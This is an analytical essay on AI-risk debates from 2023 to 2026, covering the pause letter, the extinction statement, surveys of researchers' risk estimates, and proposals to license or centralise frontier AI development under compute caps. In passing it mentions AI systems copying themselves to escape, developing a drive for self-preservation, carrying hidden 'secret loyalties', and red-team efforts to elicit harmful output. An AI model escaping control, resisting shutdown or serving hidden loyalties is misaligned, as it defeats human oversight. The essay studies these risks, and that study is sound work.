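The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the newest model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every important developer, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. The letter also called for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI and tracking of large pools of computing power. Its signatories worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, and did not want to leave decisions about these risks to "unelected tech leaders".

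According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and the heads of several campaigning and research groups. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 names by 29 March, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Some were false, because the letter had leaked onto social media and people had maliciously added others' names. The institute acknowledged that some genuine signatories disagreed with parts of the letter. The list eventually passed 31,000 names.

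The pause would have affected very few companies. The institute suggested defining "more powerful than GPT-4" by training compute, and it did not want to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on sale. It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. It rejected the objection that other countries would catch up, saying six months was too short for that. It admitted that six months was also too short for the regulation it wanted, so the pause would have had to start a longer process. No leading laboratory joined the pause.

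### Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement

Geoffrey Hinton had not signed the letter. On 1 May he announced that he had left Google to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google" (DW, *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, 2023). He wanted scientists to make sure they could control AI before expanding it further, and warned that it could produce convincing hoaxes. Because he had just given up his job at an AI company, he is harder to suspect of exaggerating AI's power to promote products, as people often suspect company heads of doing.

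On 30 May his name was among the first on the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories. They included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Russell signed, as did Bill Gates, several professors at Chinese universities and a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta, the owner of Facebook, had signed.

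Unlike the pause letter, the statement did not call for any particular action, which helps explain how the heads of companies that had not paused could sign it. The centre, a non-profit, wanted a text short enough that people with severe worries could voice them and see how many others shared them. Signing also implied no view about who should build AI, and one signatory, Emad Mostaque, ran Stability AI, which was known for publishing its image models for anyone to run.

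The sentence compares AI with nuclear war only as a priority. It also lists pandemics, and viruses have little in common with nuclear weapons in how they kill, who can make them or how governments might control them. Someone could therefore sign while believing that AI resembled nuclear weapons in no practical respect. The centre's press release went further, with a headline that described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about its size. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and needed to make the same effort over AI. He also wanted the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed.

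Some readers took the statement as a claim about how the harm would happen. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay published the following year by Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, criticizes attempts to equate AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack. It recommends comparing AI with nuclear winter instead, in which damage spreads through global systems in complex and uncertain ways. This is a fair objection to the headline and much of the commentary, but the statement itself is compatible with both sudden and spreading harm.

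Neither document can show what AI researchers in general believed, because nobody counted the people who read it and declined to sign.

### What worries researchers most

The newest large survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), covered worries but not probabilities. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. One question asked respondents to write down their biggest worry about AI. The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand, and only 3.4 per cent named existential risk. Deliberate harm by criminals and others was the most common answer (10.6 per cent), followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Slightly more people named control of AI by a few companies or other actors (3.9) than existential risk.

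The figure is low partly because the team counted related worries separately: alignment and control (4.0 per cent), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0), unspecified safety fears (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0). Adding all of these to existential risk gives at most 12 per cent, and probably less, because one answer could count under as many as three categories. Even at 12 per cent, a large majority were most worried about something else.

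O'Donovan and colleagues treat this as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives. It does correct the impression that most researchers regard extinction as their main concern, but it does not show how likely they think extinction is. A researcher might put the chance at 5 per cent and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The team deliberately avoided asking for probabilities because, in its view, asking for them treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are.

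Opinions about the technology's future did affect the answers. Of the 51 per cent of respondents who agreed that AGI was inevitable, 5 per cent worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not. Respondents who did not think AGI inevitable were much more likely to worry about hype.

### The 5 per cent figure

The survey that O'Donovan and colleagues criticized is the source of the best-known number in this debate. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wrote to people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 responded. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that each participant received one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".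 The questions differed in the cause or the period they mentioned:

| Cause or period in the question | Answers | Median | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The questions covered more than extinction, though headlines reported the result as a 5 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Katja Grace, who led the survey, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods that it isn't clear how much of the probability participants assigned to literal extinction. Some of their written comments suggest it was a small part.

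The 1,321 answers have a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked by size, so it is the same whether the people above it say 6 per cent or 90. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, so high answers raise it, and no one can offset an answer of 90 per cent by answering below zero. For example, answers of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 60 per cent have a median of 5 and a mean of 15.6. A newspaper could accurately report either figure as what researchers think, but neither describes a shared opinion, since nearly half the group answered 10 per cent or more and many others answered close to zero.

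Wording also changed the answers in ways that make little logical sense. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances might cause such a disaster, so the second question should have produced a lower figure than the first, but it produced a higher one. AI Impacts had assigned the questions at random, so differences between the groups probably don't explain the result. Perhaps describing how the disaster would happen made it easier to imagine.

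Nearly everyone also answered a fourth question. Assuming that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, they divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst outcome again had a median of 5 per cent, but its mean was only 9 per cent. People who would otherwise have given very high figures may have lowered them to leave room for good outcomes.

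Forecasts of timing were even less consistent. The survey's combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2116, even though an occupation consists of tasks.

The largest known effect of wording comes from a different study, in which Karger and colleagues first told a group of people how unlikely some other events are, such as death by lightning (about 1 in 300,000), then asked them to give the chance of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those given under the usual wording. AI Impacts replies that, as far as Grace knows, researchers have seen this only once, and that someone who believed the chance was tiny would more naturally enter 0 or 1 per cent than 5. This makes it unlikely that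 the median merely reflects a habit of typing 5, but it doesn't show that people can reliably tell a 5 per cent chance from a 1 per cent chance of something that has never happened.

### The people who did not answer

AI Impacts received responses from 15 per cent of the working addresses it contacted. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which matches the number of people who started their survey, but the 4,260 responses they analysed come to 4.3 per cent of the people they emailed. In principle, the views of the people who did not respond could overturn either survey's result.

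People alarmed about AI may have been more likely to take part in the AI Impacts survey. To limit this bias, Grace's team described the subject in its invitation only as the future of AI progress, sent many reminders and paid participants, in many cases $50. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit in protest when extinction came up. The team also looked separately at participants who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Their median was also 5 per cent, which is good evidence that people already worried about AI did not produce the figure.

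It is weaker evidence about people who consider such surveys misguided. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because of how the survey framed its questions. When AI Impacts invited people who had refused its 2024 survey to explain why, only twelve did. Two disliked the results they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI or less attention for "systemic problems". Nobody knows how many others felt the same way. Other gaps in participation instead lower the survey's estimates of the danger, because researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond and gave higher estimates when they did.

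People who choose to attend a talk on AI risk can give much higher estimates than researchers do. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after the talk, and matched both sets of answers for 89 of about 180 people. They adapted the first AI Impacts question by telling respondents to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The median estimate was about 50 per cent before the talk, ten times the researchers' figure, and about 70 per cent afterwards.

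That rise of 20 points exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose by only 6 points, and 61 per cent of the audience did not change their answer. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it, but these numbers are too small to show a trend.

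Kestin and Soares also asked whether people agreed with the 2023 extinction statement. Before the talk, 93 per cent did, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who attend a talk with that title are not typical, and that some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The results show how one audience responded to one event, and are almost no help in judging how worried the public is.

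### Whether the unworried have heard the argument

Some researchers may disagree about the risk because they don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this idea with 111 people who had worked or published in machine learning, about 10 per cent of the 1,090 who received the survey. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the study.

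Participants rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, and how far they agreed with nine statements. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a tool that would have no goals of its own and that humans could switch off if it misbehaved, and they thought talk of catastrophe was overstated. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Even so, 77 per cent of all participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent thought those risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible if a person thinks the danger is real but smaller than others say.

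Only 21 per cent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. Those who knew the safety ideas tended to be more worried. For example, 15 per cent of people familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

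The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was modest, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers. It may have arisen because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The safety researchers, who were both the best informed and the most worried, could also have produced part of it. In AI Impacts' much larger sample, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those given by people who had not.

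Field also ran an experiment to test whether reading warnings makes people more concerned. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three were warnings: Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about several dangerous technologies, and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic account of the near future. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* news story about AI that did not mention extinction. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing. Concern rose slightly overall, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the news story.

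If ignorance explained most of the scepticism, reading Russell would probably have changed some people's views. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes' reading is also a poor substitute for knowing the subject. The experiment doesn't support Field's explanation, but it doesn't rule it out either.

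### What opinion can establish

Grace argues that surveys like hers are useful because people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Her survey refutes both that claim and the claim that researchers agree the danger is great. When Michael and colleagues surveyed 327 computational linguistics researchers in 2022, 36 per cent thought AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

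AI specialists and expert forecasters disagree about the size of the risk. Grace and colleagues caution that their participants are experts in AI, not in forecasting. In 2022, Karger and colleagues asked both kinds of expert to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3 per cent among AI specialists and 0.38 per cent among "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Neither group has a record of predicting human extinction, because it has never happened, and skill at predicting elections and wars may not carry over.

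A survey participant's estimate of 5 per cent also gives a reader no reasoning to check. It might rest on years of study or on a guess made in seconds, whereas Carlsmith's 5 per cent comes with six premises that a critic can dispute one at a time. The similarity of the two figures is therefore weak evidence that either is right. Both large surveys also predate the AI agents and security incidents of 2026. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

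Surveys are more reliable when they ask researchers what they want, because the answers don't depend on a forecast. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in October 2023, seven months after the pause letter, and 70 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Thirty-five per cent said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, including 5 per cent who chose "much slower", while 27 per cent preferred the current speed and 39 per cent something faster. In 2024 most respondents to a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. Most also wanted advanced AI models to be open source, though the survey didn't define the term.

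## Proposals to confine advanced AI to a few developers, 2023 to 2026

Two weeks before the extinction statement, one of its signatories, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that he wanted a government agency to decide which companies could build the most powerful systems. Others went further and proposed limiting the work to one alliance, one government or a single laboratory for the whole world. The proposals differ over who would decide, who would lose the right to build, and how governments would stop those excluded from building.

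### Licences for the largest developers

At a hearing on 16 May, Senator John Kennedy asked three witnesses what they would do about AI if they were "queen or king for a day". According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman said he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. The agency would write safety standards, and each model would have to pass tests before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would audit the results.

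Altman told another senator that the scheme was meant only for models approaching AGI, not for the models of 2023. The Washington Times (2023) reported that he preferred to set the threshold by what a model could do but accepted that lawmakers might use computing power instead. Senators of both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, supported a federal agency for AI, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

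Of the other witnesses, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, wanted a safety review before any wide release, like the one the US drug regulator gives new medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted the law to regulate risky uses of AI, for example in elections, rather than the technology itself, so nobody would need permission to train a large model. Her approach suits harms from people using AI badly, but it offers little protection against a system that might escape before anyone used it.

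Six days after the hearing, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) extended Altman's idea to the whole world. Altman and two colleagues suggested two ways to coordinate the leading developers. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. An international authority modelled on the IAEA would inspect every effort above some threshold and could restrict the use of its systems. Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects would need no licence or audit. Critics soon replied that OpenAI was asking for rules that would protect it from competitors.

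OpenAI did not want to stop work on superintelligence altogether. The cost of building it was falling every year and the number of builders was rising, so stopping them might take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. The same trends would make licensing harder, because an agency would also have to find every unlicensed builder. OpenAI hoped to find them by tracking computing power and energy, which works only while dangerous systems need a lot of both.

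In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University worked out how licensing might grow from existing government rules. The paper builds on an approach that Anderljung and colleagues, among others, had advanced in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), under which models that take more compute to train get more scrutiny. At first a developer would only notify the government before a very large training run. Later it would submit a risk assessment, and eventually it might have to wait for approval, as people do before a rocket launch or some high-risk biological experiments. To catch undeclared runs, auditors could send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in large data centres. A chip that did not answer in time might be in use for secret training.

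A company that refused to cooperate could not accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier model. Belfield expected the rules to affect five to ten of the world's largest companies. He thought the cost of training had already shut out universities, start-ups and open-source groups, so the rules would not be what excluded them.

### One project for the United States and its allies

Belfield expected the cost of a frontier training run, then $10 million to $100 million, to reach $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade. Only governments and the largest technology companies could then afford one, and he preferred that the United States and its allies carry out such runs together. He modeled the arrangement on the F-35 fighter aircraft, which Lockheed Martin builds for a group of countries that share the cost and receive technology partly according to what they pay. The partners would probably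 include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European countries. The US government would make most of the decisions, and allies and companies could object or leave.

The partnership would begin with a single pilot model. If that went well, the remaining private and national projects could join, and chip makers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership. Companies that stayed independent would then be unable to buy those chips to train their models.

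Belfield compares the partnership with private and purely national projects on seven qualities. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resisting misuse, second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate. He reasons that an American president who had to keep several governments on board could not easily plan a surprise attack or misuse the system at home. That protection lasts only while the United States needs its partners. It needs them now because the most advanced chips are made in Taiwan with Dutch machines, but it might need them less once the partnership had a very capable system.

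Forethought, a research organisation, has described a project in which the allies would have votes. It collected this work in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) and does not plan to continue most of it. *An international project to develop AGI* models the project on Intelsat, the international consortium that ran early communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later by buying shares. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI.

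The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to win every ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as which company to hire and when to release a model, would need two-thirds. The United States and the other founders, who would hold 15 per cent, would together have just over two-thirds, and nobody could reach that threshold without the United States. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model and have access to a switch that could disable the project's data centres. The author suspects that the United States might not accept the switches.

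Countries outside the project would receive some of its profits and could buy access to its models, provided they did not attack members or train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP of computation without permission. A country that broke these conditions would lose all AI-related trade. The author concedes that the plan under-represents most of the world's population, and has become more hesitant about it since first writing, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to make companies solve the problem of controlling AI by themselves.

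### One government project

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how such a project might work, without arguing for or against it. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and can control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government took most of the advanced chips, nobody else could train a frontier model, even though the companies would still belong to their shareholders. Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts.

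No competitor or ally would have the standing to object to a project like this, so many of the safety features Hastings-Woodhouse recommends would give people inside it ways to object. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to approve or refuse new training runs. Any member of the technical staff could raise a formal dissent, and someone else would argue it so that the dissenter could stay anonymous. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe before each new stage. Researchers would report on their models at regular intervals, after each large increase in compute, and whenever a model showed any of a list of dangerous abilities.

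The project would also have to be willing to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly if the evidence showed that nobody could do it safely. That would be hard for a government that started the project to win a race. A board that relied on the project's leaders for information might also be as easy to overrule as the scientists who disagreed with General Groves.

### One facility for the world

In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth wrote in the *Financial Times* that "God-like AI" could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. According to Longreads' summary, *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), he asked AI companies to do more alignment research, cooperate instead of competing, and be open to government oversight. Hogarth also imagined confining the most dangerous work to a secure "island". Later that year Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium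 (MAGIC)*, proposed a single institution to do that work for the whole world.

Only MAGIC would be allowed to train AI models above a compute limit, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggested setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. States would create it by treaty, perhaps with the United States and China among the first to sign. They would ban all other training above the limit, whether by companies, universities or governments. Specialized systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, could continue.

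To enforce the limit, member states would order cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to refuse any training run that exceeded it. Cloud companies already track the size of their customers' jobs. A developer could avoid this check by buying its own chips, so members would also keep a directory of advanced chips. They would deny chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed outside the treaty or broke it. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model.

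Inside the facility, researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to redesign them so that people could understand them and predict their limits. They would build something more capable only after proving the earlier version safe. If they could not prove it, they would stop and wait for new ideas.

Secrecy would be strict, with the computers cut off from outside networks. Scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and face prison for leaking. They would also have to promise not to do similar work after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a possible site because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

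Members would first share scientific discoveries from specialized AI, such as new medicines, and later share profits from general systems if MAGIC managed to make any of them safe. Every country could join the ban and receive a share, but only a few carefully chosen experts would enter the laboratory.

Hausenloy and colleagues admit several weaknesses:

- Better methods could make powerful models cheap to train, and compute would then be a poor guide to danger. MAGIC would have to keep lowering its limit.
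- Safer designs would probably perform worse than ordinary ones, and there is little experimental evidence that they work.
- Some safety research is itself dangerous. A way to get the same ability from a smaller opaque model would, if it leaked, make the largest models much stronger.
- One laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many independent ones. A network of fewer than ten could help, but would be harder to guard.
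- Admitting scientists from many countries would make the alliance stronger and its secrets less safe.

They also do not address whether governments would ever agree to the plan, which is the largest difficulty. Their precedents do not help much. They cite the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people, but Soviet spies penetrated it. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, succeeded where industry had safer substitutes. Nobody yet has a safer design that can do what the banned AI models would do.

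*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a follow-up addressed to the governments attending Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, adds a lower threshold. Companies could train models between the two thresholds if they first convinced a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Miotti acknowledges that experts do not know how to demonstrate this, so in practice these models might also be banned. Governments would rehearse switching AI off, for example by having OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes. Countries that refused to join would face sanctions. Under Miotti's timetable, most major AI powers would have signed a treaty within a year of the summit, but none did.

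In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes that, for the foreseeable future, no developer be allowed to combine great autonomy, broad ability and superhuman intelligence in one system unless humanity as a whole later decides to allow it. Companies could still sell powerful tools. Aguirre wants hard limits on the compute used to run AI as well as to train it, and would have chip makers build the limits into the chips.

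### What a compute threshold catches

Most of these plans define the restricted models by training compute, because officials can measure it before a model exists. They often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, and sometimes only after millions of people have used it. A simple formula gives a good estimate of the compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

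A token is a word or a piece of a word in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP).

This is more than six times MAGIC's limit, so nobody outside MAGIC could train the model. It is also about a sixteenth of the 10²⁶ FLOP at which President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report to the government, so the developer would not have had to report it under that order. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Belfield's figures, so MAGIC's limit would have prevented anyone outside MAGIC from repeating a training run that OpenAI had already completed.

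Any fixed threshold becomes weaker as methods improve. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put gains in the efficiency of AI methods at about sixfold a year. At that rate developers could match the 70-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the compute after one year, and a thirty-sixth after two:

| Years later | Compute to match the example model | Limit as strict as the original 10²⁴ |
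|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 1.05 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 1.8 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 | 2.9 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

The model falls below MAGIC's limit after log 6.3 ÷ log 6 years, which is about a year and ten days. MAGIC could lower the limit, as its designers intended, but enforcing it would then be much harder. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a single H100 could reach the last figure in the table in about four and a half months. Inspectors would have to look for individual chips instead of large data centres.

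The higher thresholds already appear to be out of date. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. A threshold of 10²⁶ would not have covered those models, and the Intelsat plan's threshold of 10²⁷ was more than ten times the compute used to train any of them. Kaplan added that outsiders had typically overestimated the company's training compute, so a regulator would need audited figures from developers.

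This also weakens Belfield's case for a joint project. He based it on the prospect that training runs could reach 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, and warned that large gains in efficiency would make his proposals less compelling. Limits on compute might still slow AI down indirectly, because researchers with fewer chips might discover better methods more slowly. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The sixfold rate comes from a period without a cap on compute, and could be lower under one.

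The capability thresholds Altman prefers would avoid the problem of efficiency, but a regulator would then need to know a model's abilities before training began, which even developers cannot reliably predict. Regulators would probably need to use compute to decide which training runs to watch and tests to decide which models to restrict.

### Whether one project would be safer

Supporters of a single project say it would end the race between companies and be easier to guard. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a "CERN for AI"*, Brundage argues that merging the leading efforts into one secure and transparent project deserves more serious study than it has had. Another argument is that each group building very powerful AI has a chance of making a fatal mistake, so fewer groups would mean fewer chances.

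Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether the United States and its allies should combine their AGI development into one project, and finds the advantages smaller than they look. Western companies would no longer cut corners to beat one another, but regulation might achieve much of this without a merger. Rivalry also gives companies a reason to look for faults in each other's systems, and they publish safety research partly to appear more responsible than their competitors.

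The United States might extend its lead over China by pooling its chips, which would give it time to slow down at the most dangerous point, between human-level AI and superintelligence. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, and a US government that had justified the project by the need to beat China would find it politically difficult to stop and wait.

A single project would involve a similar trade-off in security. It would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would be a more valuable target for theft. Forethought therefore expects that a merger would do more to keep advanced models from criminals and weaker states than from China, which would try harder to steal them.

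The main argument against a single project is that its leaders might seize power. They would control the strongest AI in the West, with no competitor to expose wrongdoing and less need to sell their best systems to anyone else. The project would also be closely tied to the government meant to supervise it. Forethought worries about "secret loyalties", where someone trains an AI to serve a particular person while it appears to serve everyone. Fewer outside experts would be able to notice this in a single project. Rules could require the project to share its models and submit to checks, but its leaders could ignore those rules once they were powerful enough, whereas a company that stops selling its best product loses customers to a rival.

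Honest mistakes are also harder to catch when a developer has no rivals. No independent group could check the Manhattan Project's calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

Forethought considers it very unclear whether merging AI projects into one would be good, but guesses that it would probably be bad because it would concentrate power. This guess depends partly on how likely each disaster is. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from loss of control below 10 per cent. Someone who put it at 50 per cent could accept all of Forethought's arguments about dictatorship and still prefer a single project, provided it would be more careful, which is doubtful if the merger also made China speed up.

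Some people think there will be only one project, whatever anyone prefers, because training will become too expensive for more. Forethought replies that a second project can still pay for itself if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. A government could also stop the leader from getting too far ahead, for example by requiring it to sell rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. This would preserve competition by spreading powerful models more widely, which plans such as MAGIC aim to prevent.

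### How the limits would end

A temporary monopoly needs a rule for ending it, but most proposals say little about this. The Intelsat plan would replace its interim terms by 2045 or within five years of the project developing AGI, whichever comes first. By then the project might have had AGI for several years, and the country with 52 per cent of the votes would be negotiating from a very strong position.

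In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a treaty in which China and the members of NATO agree to cap training compute. Finke assumes that no signatory could shut down another's data centres, so countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke also examines earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of them specifies an achievement that would make the treaty unnecessary, and they mostly explain how a country may leave before the treaty's goal is met.

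Finke grades several conditions for relaxing the cap by how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily countries could verify them, and how much freedom they leave each country:

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | Developers could prepare to speed up as soon as it passes |
| A country invokes extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Others may dispute whether the events justify leaving |
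| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Safe use of weaker AI reveals little about stronger AI |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | The project would still have to decide what is safe |
| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium | Experts do not agree on what is enough |

Finke considers accuracy most important, which favours the last condition, but even a precise safety test can mislead. Finke describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues (2025), in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early.

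Finke recommends postponing the choice of a condition for relaxing the cap, because none is good enough yet. The cap would last five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions. If the signatories could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty for two more years or end it. Any country that wanted the cap to end would have an advantage, since it could refuse to agree. Finke suggests that a smaller group of signatories could make the decision, but the excluded countries would then have less reason to join.

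A country could also withdraw at four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose that period because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so signatories would have time to respond if an outsider began building one. Withdrawals from earlier treaties have caused trouble. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under such a clause, and many countries still do not recognize North Korea's departure from the NPT. Finke would leave the clause out if no country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

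Finke imagines signatories loosening the treaty in stages by raising the cap, but it would also loosen if they left the cap unchanged. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, it would be 6⁵, or 7,776, times higher after five years. A country that never exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP could then train a model as capable as one that would have needed nearly 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP when the treaty began. To keep the restriction equally strict, the signatories would have to agree to lower the cap every year.

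## Replies from researchers of present-day harms, 2023 to 2026

Almost every plan to confine AI to a few developers is based on what future systems might do. Researchers who study AI's present harms, such as reproducing racial bias, monitoring workers and spreading false information, began objecting to this focus within days of the pause letter. They complained that warnings of extinction divert attention from present harms, that a narrow group has decided what counts as the danger, and that the warnings advertise the companies' products. Evidence against one of these complaints may not affect the other two.

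### The answer to the pause letter

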